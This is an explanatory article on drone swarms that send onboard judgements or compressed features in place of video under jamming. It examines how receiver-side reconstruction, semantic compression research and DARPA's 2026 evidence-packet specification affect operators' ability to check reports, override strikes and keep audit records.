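# Drone swarms that send conclusions instead of sensor data: onboard assessment and human oversight

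## What a drone sends when it cannot send video

A military drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries sensors, a radio and sometimes a weapon. A drone swarm is a group of these aircraft that coordinate among themselves, so that one person can direct several at once. In the older arrangement, the aircraft sent video to the ground and people there decided what it showed, which required a fast and steady radio link. Where an enemy jams the radio or listens to it, militaries now try to have the aircraft do the analysis and send back a result, such as "armoured vehicle, this position, 90 percent" or "target destroyed".

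Onboard assessment is analysis on the drone that ends in a judgement about a target or the result of a strike. A conclusion-only report contains that judgement (a label, a position, a confidence figure) without the sensor data behind it. Such reports are attractive because they are tiny, but they leave the recipient with very little to check.

### From the camera to the operator's screen

The camera produces a stream of still frames. Real-time software has to process 30 or more of them a second, each with millions of pixels, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS. A detector, usually a trained neural network, draws a box round each thing it recognises and attaches a label and a score. A tracker then joins the boxes from successive frames, so that a truck visible in 300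 frames counts as one truck with a path and a speed. A further step turns the track into a claim, such as that the object is an armoured vehicle, that it is heading for the bridge or that it has stopped burning. The radio transmits whatever the designers chose, and the ground station displays it as video, a still picture or a symbol on a map.

Each stage of processing discards information. The detector drops everything outside its boxes. The tracker can hide disagreement between frames, so that an object labelled "tank" in 200 frames and "tractor" in 100 is reported simply as a tank. The person on the ground can trace a report back only to the earliest stage whose output the drone transmitted.

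Verifying a drone's label requires evidence that does not simply repeat the machine's judgement. Its confidence score does not qualify, because the software computes it from the same pixels as the label. A score of 90 percent means, at best, that labels with this score were right nine times in ten on similar test images. It gives no such assurance for a camouflage pattern or season missing from those images. CSIS reports that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence therefore keeps a separate set of test pictures, which can show the same tank in other colours, hidden in a bush or under an anti-drone net.

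### Why the link fails

A small drone typically receives commands on one radio channel and sends video on another. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that a jammer usually finds the operator's frequencies and broadcasts a stronger signal on them, so the drone crashes or, if it has the function, flies home. The signal can also drop in and out. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a reportedly intercepted recording in which a Ukrainian attack drone loses its signal several times in one flight. A contested link is a radio connection that an enemy may jam, intercept or locate, and it may be slow or patchy as often as it is dead. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”* cites an estimate from earlier in the war, by the British think tank RUSI, that Russia had at least one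 major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front.

Sending less data is one of several ways to cope with jamming, and cost is part of its appeal. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, found that jamming had not defeated Ukraine's fleet of small drones, which switch channels automatically and exploit gaps in Russian coverage. Some drones also trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries full video and is immune to radio jamming. Euromaidan Press calls the cable the best way to evade jamming entirely, and suggests that onboard guidance over the last stretch of the flight may be a cheaper one.

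Sending data by radio can also reveal the transmitter's location to direction-finding equipment. *Edge AI Enabled UAVs with Minimal Communication* (2023), an Australian project brief from the Defence Innovation Network, assumes that the risk of detection rises with the length and frequency of communication, which makes continuous video about the worst case. The brief proposes that drones process their data on board and send only key information to a user whose location must stay secret. Watling's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Russian forces use drones to search systematically for Ukrainian drone pilots and command posts, then strike them with artillery, glide bombs and other weapons. Watling does not attribute these finds to radio emissions, so his account is evidence only of the danger of being found.

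The remaining problem would exist without any enemy. Aircraft on one channel divide its capacity, so a channel of 1 megabit per second leaves each of ten drones with 100 kilobits. DARPA's *Semantically-Aware ISR*, a 2026 call for proposals from the Pentagon's research agency, observes that video from small drones routinely exceeds what tactical links can carry, particularly when several fly at once. (ISR is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, the military term for gathering information with sensors.)

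American military buyers now treat unreliable communications as normal. NSIN, a US defence innovation office, told companies in 2025 to expect a fully contested spectrum in operations against a near-peer enemy. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, has asked for mixed swarms that can complete missions when communications are denied or intermittent. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing drone swarm crucible* (2026) reports that entrants had to fly at least four drones at once.

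### The case for sending less

The military argument for conclusion-only reports is that in a jammed sector the alternative to a short message is no message, rather than the video critics tend to compare it with. DARPA says the aircraft either delivers relevant evidence under these conditions or is of limited use. A scout that finds an armoured column but cannot report it does not help the people in the column's path. Requiring video before anyone acted would not make decisions better informed, because commanders would still decide, using an older position or a guess, and a strike on an outdated position can kill bystanders too.

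The argument holds even with a perfect link, because human attention is also limited. CSIS reports that Ukraine's military takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day. Drones produce data faster than people can process it, and tired analysts miss things. Ukraine's streaming system, VEZHA, already uses software to rank live feeds by how much is happening in them, and moves drones over empty fields down the list. A person responsible for dozens of feeds therefore watches what software selected, even if all the video arrives. People cannot realistically inspect everything a large swarm records, so it is unfair to treat the loss of full inspection as a drawback of onboard assessment.

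Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes Russia and Ukraine as racing for drones that could bypass jamming, need fewer operators and reduce human limitations in identifying targets. A CSIS study reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from roughly 10 to 20 percent to roughly 70 to 80 percent, and that one or two drones can often do the work of eight or nine. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell such systems, so the figures need some caution. They also concern steering to a target the pilot has already picked, so they are not evidence that a drone can pick the right target itself.

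There is a strong case that a drone on a bad link should send less than video, but it doesn't establish how much less. DARPA, which makes the argument about as forcefully as anyone, also asks for pieces of images and reasons along with the confidence figures.

### Four levels of reporting

| What crosses the link | What the operator can check | What the operator takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full video | The object, its surroundings, its behaviour over time, and things the software missed | That the camera pointed at the right place |
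| Selected image pieces with context | Whether the object in the picture fits the label | That nothing important lay outside the pieces |
| Compressed features, from which the ground station rebuilds a scene | Whether the scene is coherent and agrees with other information | That the details in the scene were really there |
| Conclusion-only report | Whether the claim is plausible, given the map, the time and other sources | The judgement itself |

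An operator watching full video can notice things nobody asked about, such as people climbing out of the truck or a second vehicle that the detector missed.

At the next level the drone sends regions of interest, the parts of the image that its software rates worth sending, perhaps with a coarse background and a record of movement. An operator who sees a tractor labeled "tank" can reject the label, but cannot tell when the software has left something out. If the detector overlooked a bus behind the tank, none of the regions will show the bus, and nothing on the screen will indicate that it is missing.

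A drone can also send compressed features, which are numbers or symbols that keep what a chosen task needs and discard the rest of the scene. This technique is called semantic compression. The ground station then builds a viewable scene from the features, a step called receiver-side reconstruction. The result may look like a photograph, but some of its detail can come from what the reconstruction software learned about scenes in general. If the software on the aircraft mistook a tractor for a tank, the ground station may draw a convincing tank. An operator who checks the label against that picture is not checking it independently, because both depend on the aircraft software's judgement.

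If a drone reports tanks on a road but sends no sensor data, the operator can check the report only against outside evidence, such as whether tanks could be on that road at all or whether another source saw them. Matching reports from other drones in the swarm help less than they seem to if they run the same detector, since the same camouflage may fool them all.

### What a look costs in time

Suppose a drone reports an armoured vehicle and the operator wants to see it. A 50-kilobyte image crop is 400,000 bits, so it would take 40 seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second and 400 seconds at 1 kilobit per second. These are the two lowest speeds at which DARPA wants its prototypes to keep working.

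| Message | At 10 kilobits per second | At 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Image crop, 50 kilobytes | 40 seconds | 400 seconds |
| Conclusion-only report, 200 bytes | 0.16 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

These ideal times leave out error correction, lost packets and the other drones on the channel. If ten drones share 10 kilobits per second equally, each gets 1 kilobit per second, so the right-hand column applies to all of them.

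A vehicle at 36 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in 40 seconds and 4 kilometres in 400, so by the time the crop arrives, the vehicle has left the place it shows. The operator can accept a smaller picture. One of 5 kilobytes would take 4 or 40 seconds to send, but it might show a vehicle's outline without showing who stands next to it. Alternatively, the drone can send the report at once and the crop afterwards. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves the operator with a definite answer on the screen some minutes before the evidence for it arrives. The operator will be tempted to act on the answer, and people are prone to accept a machine's output even against available evidence (automation bias).

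A stop command is as short as a drone's conclusion, so it can cross any working link in a second or two, but getting the operator a reason to send it takes longer.

### Approving, stopping and setting limits

An override is a human command that stops or changes a machine's action before it takes effect. Whether an override is possible depends on which of the three common forms of human control is used.

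A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot act until that person approves the action, and on the loop if the weapon acts by itself but the person can stop it. In the third form of oversight, people set limits beforehand, such as an area, a time period and a class of target, and the weapon operates within them without further contact.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons in the United States, uses its own terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself, but is designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates these terms with "in the loop" and "on the loop". It also notes that a White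 House memorandum has ordered a review of the directive within 90 days.

A human in the loop may have less control than the term suggests. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, so the operator's approval may come before launch, with no way to withdraw it. A human on the loop needs a working link to intervene. An operator who wants to see the 50-kilobyte crop at 10 kilobits per second needs well over 40 seconds between the report and the impact. If the link drops, the weapon cannot distinguish an operator who agrees from one whose "stop" never arrived. The only human control left is then the limits set beforehand, even if the manual still calls it supervision.

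Limits set in advance still apply when communications are jammed, but they can become outdated. The directive requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must break off or ask the operator. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm against a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to that formation.

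The same aircraft can fall under different forms of control at different times. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The directive covers only weapons, so an unarmed scout that reports "armoured vehicle" to an artillery battery falls outside it, even if the battery then fires on that vehicle.

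### Two kinds of judgement, four questions

Identifying a target as an "armoured vehicle" takes different evidence from judging that it has been "destroyed". To identify a target, software compares an object with what objects of that class look like. To judge an outcome, it has to compare the object's current state with its earlier one, often through smoke, and a vehicle with an intact hull may still be disabled. The military calls this second task battle damage assessment, and NSIN lists it separately from targeting. A false "armoured vehicle" label can lead to a strike on the wrong people, while a false "destroyed" leaves a threat in place and a false "still working" can lead to a second strike that hits people who have come to help.

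For both kinds of judgement, and for a laboratory prototype as much as for an air-defence battery, the same questions show how much human oversight is left:

1. What is sent? The answer is one of the four levels, or a mixture that changes with the link.
2. What can the operator inspect? This covers whatever reaches the operator from any source in time to be of use, and whether it is independent of the machine's judgement.
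3. Can an override arrive in time? The window has to hold the report, the look, the decision and the command.
4. What record survives? An audit trail is a record from which others can later reconstruct what the system sensed, concluded and did, and what people approved. A scout that lands can bring its full video home in memory. An attack drone usually destroys its memory along with its target, and then the 200 bytes it sent may be all that an investigator ever gets from it.

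## Research systems that compress meaning and rebuild the scene

Semantic compression mainly encodes whatever helps with a chosen task, such as finding vehicles, and software at the receiving end fills in the rest of the scene. A format such as JPEG, by contrast, is designed to shrink a photograph while keeping all of it looking roughly right.

### From image to message and back

An encoder, usually a trained neural network, first turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. Joshi and Gurusamy (2026), in *Context-Aware Information Transfer via Digital Semantic Communication in UAV-Based Networks*, use an encoder that cuts the image into square patches and stores each patch in the space that one pixel took before. With patches of 2 by 2 pixels the message is a quarter of the size of the raw image, and with patches of 16 by 16 it is 1/256. Their road photographs measure 1,242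 by 375 pixels, about 11 million bits uncompressed. At 10 kilobits per second, one such picture takes nearly 19 minutes to send raw and a little over 4 seconds at the strongest setting. (JPEG would shrink it a good deal too, so the real advantage is smaller than 256-fold.)

The encoder discards detail at this point because a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers and the message has room for only three. The receiver never recovers that detail.

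The transmitter then rounds the features to a fixed set of values that a digital radio can carry, and the channel adds further errors. The receiver's decoder, a second neural network, produces an image that fits the features. It receives three numbers for each patch and must fill in the other 765 from neighbouring patches and from what roads looked like in its training images.

### What the encoder keeps

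Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave a mathematical answer to the question of which details should survive. Let X be the sensor data, Y the answer to the task and Z the message. The best encoder makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y)

I(A;B) is the mutual information between A and B, the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. For example, a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and looking at the coin removes all of it.

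The first term, I(X;Z), measures how much information about the sensor data remains in the message, and the designer wants it to be small. The second, I(Z;Y), measures how much the message reveals about the task answer, and the designer wants it to be large. The number β sets the tradeoff: the designer will accept up to β more bits of the first to gain one bit of the second. At β = 0, the best message is the same whatever the camera saw, so it carries no information. A higher β preserves finer distinctions, and Tishby and colleagues point out that no single value is right.

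The formula rewards only information about Y. This is deliberate, because someone has to define "what matters" before a summary can keep it. In the main example, speech, a transcript takes up far less space than a recording and keeps the words, so it works when Y is the text. Identifying the speaker requires a different Y and a different summary.

Real systems often train on a proxy for this objective. For example, Joshi and Gurusamy train their network to increase an image-similarity score. The formula is still a good guide to what such systems give up.

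### A lorry with a red cross

Suppose that someone at the ground station asks a question W that the designers did not have in mind. The data-processing inequality sets a ceiling on what the message can contribute:

I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;X)

The encoder made Z from X alone, so any information Z contains about the scene was already in X. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, applies the same inequality to the task answer. The inequality applies again at the receiver, where a picture made only from Z cannot contain more information about W than Z did.

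This is only an upper bound, and the true figure can be zero. For example, let Y be the vehicle type, lorry or armoured vehicle, and let W be whether it carries a medical marking such as a red cross. If the four combinations are equally likely and the camera image determines both Y and W, type and marking each carry one bit of information.

| Message | Cost, I(X;Z) | Benefit, I(Z;Y) | Objective (lower is better) | Information on the marking, I(W;Z) |
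|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type only | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 0 |
| Type and marking | 2 | 1 | 2 − β | 1 |

For any β above 1, the best message contains only the type. Adding the marking makes the objective one bit worse at every value of β, so a designer who raises β after getting a faster radio will still get a message without the marking.

After an operator receives "lorry", the chance that the vehicle has a red cross is therefore still 50 percent. A larger decoder or more computing time cannot improve on that. In practice, armies presumably paint crosses on more lorries than tanks, so the word "lorry" would shift the odds a little without settling whether this lorry has one.

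One fix is to make the marking part of the task, which takes only a single bit in the example. It is harder to list before take-off everything that might matter (markings, a white flag, people on the truck bed, a tow rope) and to train a detector that recognizes each item reliably. A person who has a photograph can decide what to look for afterwards.

The same limit applies between two programs on one aircraft. *Real-Time Edge Semantics for Drone Swarms via FPGA Perception and On-Device LLMs*, by Wang, Fortney and colleagues, describes a hardware prototype in which a chip near the sensor reduces video to a structured list of objects, their movements and their interactions. A small language model on the same board infers the group's activity and any risks from this list, without processing any pixels. The pipeline takes 66.7 milliseconds per frame and draws only about 2.9 watts. On one real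 multi-drone sequence, the onboard model made no errors in the count or the type of mission, while a general-purpose ChatGPT model made substantial ones. This was a single test, however, and a list of tracked objects is well suited to both questions. The model's risk assessment cannot take a red cross into account if the list has no entry for one.

### Why the rebuilt picture looks complete

A reader can easily see that a one-word report leaves out any marking on the lorry. A rebuilt picture has to show the side of the lorry either bare or with a cross, and it looks complete either way.

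In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove that better training cannot remove this problem entirely. They study how to recover a scene x from a measurement y = f(x) + e, where f is the process that loses information and e is noise. A measurement's feasible set is all the realistic scenes that could have produced it. If the set for one message contains a lorry with a cross and a lorry without, a decoder that always draws the same picture from that message will be wrong about one of them.

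Their theorems concern "detail transfer", in which a decoder adds a false detail to a true scene. This can happen only if the detail leaves almost no trace in the measurement. A decoder whose pictures are realistic and fit the measurement cannot add false details above a certain size, which depends on how much the measurement loses. But it will add small ones if it produces a narrow enough range of pictures, and the range is narrowest when the display shows the operator a single crisp image.

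The proofs assume a continuous process with added noise, and the tests use brain scans, satellite images and handwritten digits, so the result applies to a drone's rounded features only by analogy. The lorry argument requires only that two scenes produce the same message.

### Shortened orders in a simulated swarm

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested semantic compression on text in *Talk Less, Fly Lighter*, which makes the losses easier to follow. In the hardest of their four scenarios, eight simulated drones start at random points on a flat grid representing 2.5 by 2.5 kilometres and must reach a 500-metre square within 200 seconds. One drone receives the full order in ordinary language and shortens it with a language model. Two relay drones pass the short version to others within 700 metres, and any drone the message never reaches stays on standby.

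They compared nine language models, with ten runs of each configuration. A separate program scored how closely the short order matched the meaning of the original. Success was the share of drones that reached the target area, averaged over the four scenarios. Five of the nine show the pattern:

| Language model | Length compared with the original | Similarity of meaning | Drones that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
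| Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking | 35% | 0.493 | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 0.713 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43% | 0.728 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 0.751 | 94% |
| Grok 4 | 71% | 0.851 | 96% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that similarity and success rise together, and both measures do rank the nine models in the same order. But the similarity score is much less useful as a warning signal. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4 differ by only 0.015 in similarity, well within the variation between runs, but by 29 percentage points in success. Grok 4 exceeds Claude Sonnet 4 by about eight times as much in similarity, but by only 3 points in success. The researchers infer that Llama's very short orders left out something critical. If an order lacked a coordinate, for example, most of its text would still match, but the drone would have no destination.

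Message length is no better a guide. Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3 both cut the order to 35 percent of its length, but one lost 40 percent of the drones and the other about 6 percent.

The experiment provides little evidence about jamming. The simulated link runs at 1 megabit per second, and the compressed orders used roughly 150 to 450 bits over a minute, calculated from the reported share of the link. The uncompressed order would have been about 630 bits, which even a link of 1 kilobit per second could carry in under a second. The study therefore tests whether shortened orders still work, but not under conditions where the swarm needs them. Success also fell as the swarm grew from 2 drones to 16.

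A text order is easier to oversee than a list of image features because a person can read it. An operator could compare the long and short versions side by side, and a log could store both in very little space.

### Asking for the black car

In Joshi and Gurusamy's system, twenty ground users, such as cars with dashboard cameras, encode images, and two drones, which capture no images themselves, relay them to a central server. The researchers simulated this in the engineering program MATLAB over an area of 2 by 2 kilometres, and trained the encoder on real road photographs. The software also learns where the drones should fly and how much to compress the images.

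A written prompt steers both the encoder and the decoder, which sets the design apart. With the prompt "Analyze the traffic scene", the rebuilt images lose detail as radio noise rises, until nothing in them is recognisable. With "Focus on the black car", the car remains recognisable despite the noise, while the background is lost. This is an example of the information bottleneck, with the black car as Y.

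Joshi and Gurusamy describe the lost background as irrelevant, which is mostly true for a city looking for a stolen car. But someone deciding whether to fire on the car needs to know who is standing next to it, and an empty pavement in the rebuilt image is no evidence that the real one was empty. The decoder also works from the prompt, so it may be biased towards drawing a black car. The paper does not report what the decoder draws when there is no black car in the street.

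At a radio noise level the researchers consider realistic, the system scored about 22 percent higher on similarity than a conventional digital system, and its data was about 14 percent fresher. The similarity score combines a comparison of features with MS-SSIM, a standard measure of image structure. The researchers report the worst score across all cameras and time slots, which is stricter than reporting an average because good images cannot offset a bad one. However, each image's score is still an average over its whole area.

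Some drone studies never run an encoder on an image. In *Collaborative Computation and Migration in Multi-UAV Networks with Semantic Communication*, Li, Ou and colleagues (2026) calculate similarity from an empirical formula based on channel conditions and transmission settings, so "higher semantic similarity" in their simulation means a higher result from this formula.

### Drawing the target on a map

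*Generative Communications* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes receiver-side reconstruction furthest. It is an overview of networks in which the sender transmits minimal cues and the receiver generates the content, and a drone swarm is one of its four applications. The drone sends only its conclusion, which consists of a target and its location. The base station then uses a real map of the area to generate the scene the operator sees, with the target at that location.

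Zhang and colleagues claim that the view stays consistent with the physical environment and "avoids hallucinations that could mislead mission-critical decision-making". They illustrate this with a diagram but do not measure it.

The claim is partly right. Without a map, a generator might invent a road or add a second church to a village. A map prevents such errors, and it would also reveal the error in a report that places a tank in the middle of a lake. But these are mistakes about terrain, and a decision to strike usually depends on what is on it.

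If the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, a map does not help. The base station draws the tank at the right scale and on the right road, and the accurate surroundings make the mistake harder to doubt. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a similar problem in software that generates future views of a scene. In that software, later stages pass on and amplify an early encoding error, but the output still looks plausible.

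Checking the picture against the message would not reveal the error, because the drawn tank matches the word "tank". *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false details that contradict the received data from those that agree with it. A program can find the first kind by comparing the image with the data, but finding the second kind requires the true image or outside knowledge.

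An old map leaves things out of the rebuilt picture. If the survey dates from spring, a field hospital set up in summer will be missing from every view, as will people and parked cars, which were never on the map. By the data-processing inequality, the picture can hold no more information about the scene than the message and the map together, and the new hospital is in neither. An operator who sees a tank in an otherwise empty field might reasonably think that the drone saw an empty field. A plain symbol on the map would convey the same information without suggesting that the drone had checked the rest of the field.

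In the article's only experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 200 ordinary photographs from a public collection, reduced each to a caption or to a caption with a small version of the image, and had an image generator rebuild it. They assumed an error-free link and judged the results by CLIP similarity, which measures how closely two images match in general content.

| What the sender transmits | Payload compared with ordinary JPEG transmission | Average CLIP similarity |
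|---|---|---|
| Caption only | about 0.05% | 0.811 |
| Caption and small image | 3% to 12% | 0.853 to 0.863 |

The savings are impressive, but the test used holiday pictures, with no drone footage, map or targets. The article also doesn't give the score for two unrelated photographs, so it is hard to judge how good 0.811 is. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and note that the caption-only images changed visibly in style.

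### What an average score hides

A road photograph of 1,242 by 375 pixels contains 465,750 pixels. If a red cross on a distant lorry measures 12 by 12 pixels, it covers 0.03 percent of the picture. A reconstruction that removes the cross and gets everything else right is 99.97 percent correct by area. A slight blur over the whole image would lower many reconstruction scores more than removing the cross would, although a person could still see the cross.

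Kim and colleagues measured this effect on brain scans. They deliberately generated false structures in small patches of 1,450 images and checked whether common quality measures scored the correct version higher than the false one. In the table, 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect performance.

| Measure | False details that contradict the received data | False details that agree with it |
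|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| SHAFE (three versions) | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.75 |

MS-SSIM, which is part of the score that Joshi and Gurusamy use, did fairly well on the first kind of error. On the second kind it scored 0.21, far worse than chance, rating the false image higher in about four out of five comparisons. The number might differ for road scenes, but the same weakness should appear there, because these measures weight all parts of the image equally and the errors are small and local. SHAFE, the researchers' own measure, gives extra weight to the patches that differ most.

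Human viewers did no better in a small trial. Two experts tried to tell the images with planted errors from ordinary reconstructions and were right 50.5 percent of the time.

Overall image quality can improve even as false details appear. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of accelerated MRI scans in which 94.5 percent of cases had good or fair image quality, but the software introduced new artefacts in 84.8 percent of sequences. In two patients, the artefacts looked like signs of disease, which other scans ruled out.

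A more useful test for targeting decisions would count specific failures, such as how often the rebuilt scene omits a marking or a bystander, or shows a tractor as a tank. None of the three main systems comes with such a count.

### The remedies on offer

None of the three tests had a person at the receiving end, so they don't show whether an operator would notice a mistake in time to intervene.

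| | Lin and colleagues | Joshi and Gurusamy | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is sent | Shortened text order | Image features chosen by a prompt | Target and position |
| What an operator could inspect | The order itself | A rebuilt image | A generated view and the map |
| Override | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; automatic rejection proposed |
| Record | None described | None described | Provenance marks proposed |
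| Evidence | Two-dimensional simulation | Simulation with real road photographs | Diagram for drones; experiment on ordinary photographs |

Zhang and colleagues offer the most safeguards. Their design gives each store of background knowledge, such as a map, a version number. If the versions at the two ends differ, the system can give priority to the authorised source, delay the picture or restrict what it shows. This doesn't help when both ends hold the same outdated copy. The design also checks safety constraints before anything else and rejects an output that breaks them, however plausible it looks. That check works only if some rule covers the error, and an image that wrongly shows a tank on a road breaks no obvious rule. The marks of provenance look more valuable, because an investigator could at least establish later that the operator was looking at a generated image.

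Iagaru and colleagues propose estimating how far apart the scenes in a feasible set are, without needing the true image. A ground station could use this estimate to warn that a message fits lorries both with and without a cross. But the estimate depends on a collection of realistic scenes and would miss possibilities missing from it. The researchers also caution against a related method, which generates many pictures from the same data and treats agreement among them as confidence. If the generator strays from realistic scenes, its pictures can all show the same false detail.

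The future work that Lin and colleagues plan is mostly about realism: three-dimensional simulation, and compression of images and other data alongside text.

Other systems send more data when the link allows it. *Hybrid Bit and Semantic Communications for UAV-Enabled Wireless Power Transfer Networks* (2026) describes a drone that switches between three modes, using the smallest payload on a weak channel and a larger one when quality matters more. A similar scheme by Zhang and colleagues sends the full image when capacity is plentiful. Both schemes use the radio link sensibly, but they give the operator the least evidence when jamming is worst, and a generative decoder can produce an equally sharp picture in every mode. Unless the screen shows which parts came from the camera, the operator cannot tell from the image whether the link is good or bad. DARPA avoids part of this problem by asking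 for pieces of the original image in its call for proposals.

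## DARPA's 2026 specification for evidence packets

On 5 August 2026, DARPA published "Semantically-Aware ISR", a call for small companies to build a module that runs on board a scout drone and selects the parts of the drone's video worth sending.

The document is a solicitation, and its figures are targets for a prototype. Nobody has yet shown that they can all be met together.

DARPA explicitly excludes weapon release, lethal engagement and the identification of named persons. The finished system may not decide on its own to use lethal force or serve as the authority for releasing a weapon. It is meant to save bandwidth and point operators to things worth their attention. The exclusions apply only to the module, however. DARPA lists "sensor-to-shooter support" among the later military uses, so a person could still order a strike from another weapon based on a packet. Granted's *DARPA Wants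 Drone Video Cut by 99 Percent* (2026), an article from a grant-advice company, suggests a practical motive for the exclusions, since a system that only chooses video faces a lighter review than one that takes part in engagement decisions.

### Mission cards

In DARPA's examples, operators ask whether access to a building has changed in the last twenty minutes, or whether a gathering fits the usual pattern of life in that place. Operators seldom want a list of every truck in view. The evidence for an answer may be a car that stops where cars normally don't, or vegetation that someone has disturbed gradually over many frames. DARPA therefore rules out designs that rely only on a detector with a fixed list of classes.

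A mission card is a compact set of instructions that a drone can execute to answer the operator's question. The operator writes what matters in ordinary language, and software converts it into the card. The card specifies the cues to look for, how they relate to their surroundings, the patterns over time, the evidence that would count against the claim, and how much uncertainty is acceptable. For the question about the building, a card might list its doors, include an instruction to compare the number of people entering with the number in earlier hours, and give a regular shift change as an innocent explanation.

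The operator must be able to change the card during the flight without retraining the software. A card of 500 bytes (an assumed size) would take 0.4 seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second and 4 seconds at 1 kilobit per second.

This partly solves the problem of the lorry with the red cross. An operator can add "look for medical markings" while the drone is in the air, so the designers do not have to foresee every question. However, the new card cannot recover information that was left out of packets already sent, because of the data-processing inequality. It works only on later frames or on earlier ones that the drone has kept.

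Writing the card involves judgement too. One of DARPA's sample tasks is to find signs of "hostile staging along a ridgeline". Camera images can't show hostility directly, so the card has to list visible signs instead, such as a parked vehicle with people waiting beside it. Those signs would also fit a family whose car has broken down. DARPA does not require the operator to read and approve the finished card, although this would be an easy safeguard before take-off, when it would use no radio time.

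*Semantics First, Pixels Later* (2026), a research paper, also takes up the idea. It uses the term "mission card" for a standing specification that the drone executes on board. The drone sends readable symbolic records instead of pixels or learned features. A person can read such a record but cannot tell from it whether the software recognised the object correctly.

### The packet and its evidence chain

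DARPA's semantic packet contains sharp regions of interest, short segments of movement track, a description of what has changed, and a coarse background. It also includes confidence, uncertainty and an explanation. The ground station converts the packet into a display for the operator. The operator can check a label against the sharp regions, but the background is less trustworthy because DARPA does not require the display to distinguish what the camera recorded from what the ground station filled in.

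Each decision to transmit should also come with a compact evidence chain of six parts. DARPA names the parts but does not define them, so the warehouse example in this table is invented.

| Part of the chain | Example | Use to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Mission clause | "Report changes in access to the warehouse" | Shows which request the packet answers |
| Cue type | People entering by the side door | Shows what kind of sign triggered it |
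| Temporal support | 14:02 to 14:17 | Shows which stretch of video to check |
| Spatial support | The side door, with its map position | Shows where in the picture to look |
| Confidence | 70 percent | Gives the software's score for the claim |
| Uncertainty | High, because a tree hides the door in half the frames | Shows how far to trust the score |

The last two parts, confidence and uncertainty, overlap. A sensible reading is that confidence is how likely the claim is to be true, and uncertainty concerns the quality of the evidence for it. For example, a score of 70 percent from fifteen minutes of clear video deserves more trust than the same score from three blurred frames.

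The times and places are probably the most valuable part, because someone else can check them. An operator who doubts the report knows which stretch of video to request, and an investigator who has the recording can go straight to 14:02. But the chain only points to the video, which no longer exists if the drone has crashed or overwritten its memory.

### What a prototype has to achieve

DARPA sets a minimum and a goal for each measure. These are the ones that matter most for oversight:

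| Measure | Minimum | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in data compared with full video | 90% | 95 to 99%, where the result stays useful |
| Task utility compared with full video | 85% | 90%, including at least one withheld scenario |
| Mission cards that no fixed list of objects could express | 3 | 6, at least 2 of them withheld until test day |
| Link speeds | 1 megabit and 100 kilobits per second | 10 kilobits and 1 kilobit per second |
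| Time from camera frame to finished packet | 500 milliseconds | 250 milliseconds |
| Extra power | 5 watts | 2 watts, without camera and radio |
| Traceability | Confidence and a reason code on packets with image regions | Evidence in time and space, with an explanation at the receiver, for regions and events |

Task utility is how well the job goes with packets compared with full video. DARPA intends to combine operators' scores with recall (the share of relevant events that the drone reports), precision (the share of its reports that are relevant), track continuity, time to first cue, reconstruction quality and performance on later tasks. It gives no weights. If all seven counted equally, a system that scored 90 percent on the other six and 55 percent on recall would average 85 percent and pass, despite missing nearly half of the relevant events.

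DARPA negotiates the final thresholds at the start of the contract, so it could still set a separate minimum for recall. That seems to be the most useful change it could make.

The withheld tests are a strength because a company cannot tune its software to a mission card it first sees on the day of the test. The evaluators also have the original video, so they can count what the drone failed to send, which an operator in the field cannot do. With only two cards, however, a system that fails one unfamiliar task in three would still pass both about 44 percent of the time, if the tasks are independent.

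The 500-millisecond limit covers only onboard work. It excludes transmission, which takes far longer on a slow link, and the time the operator needs to review the packet.

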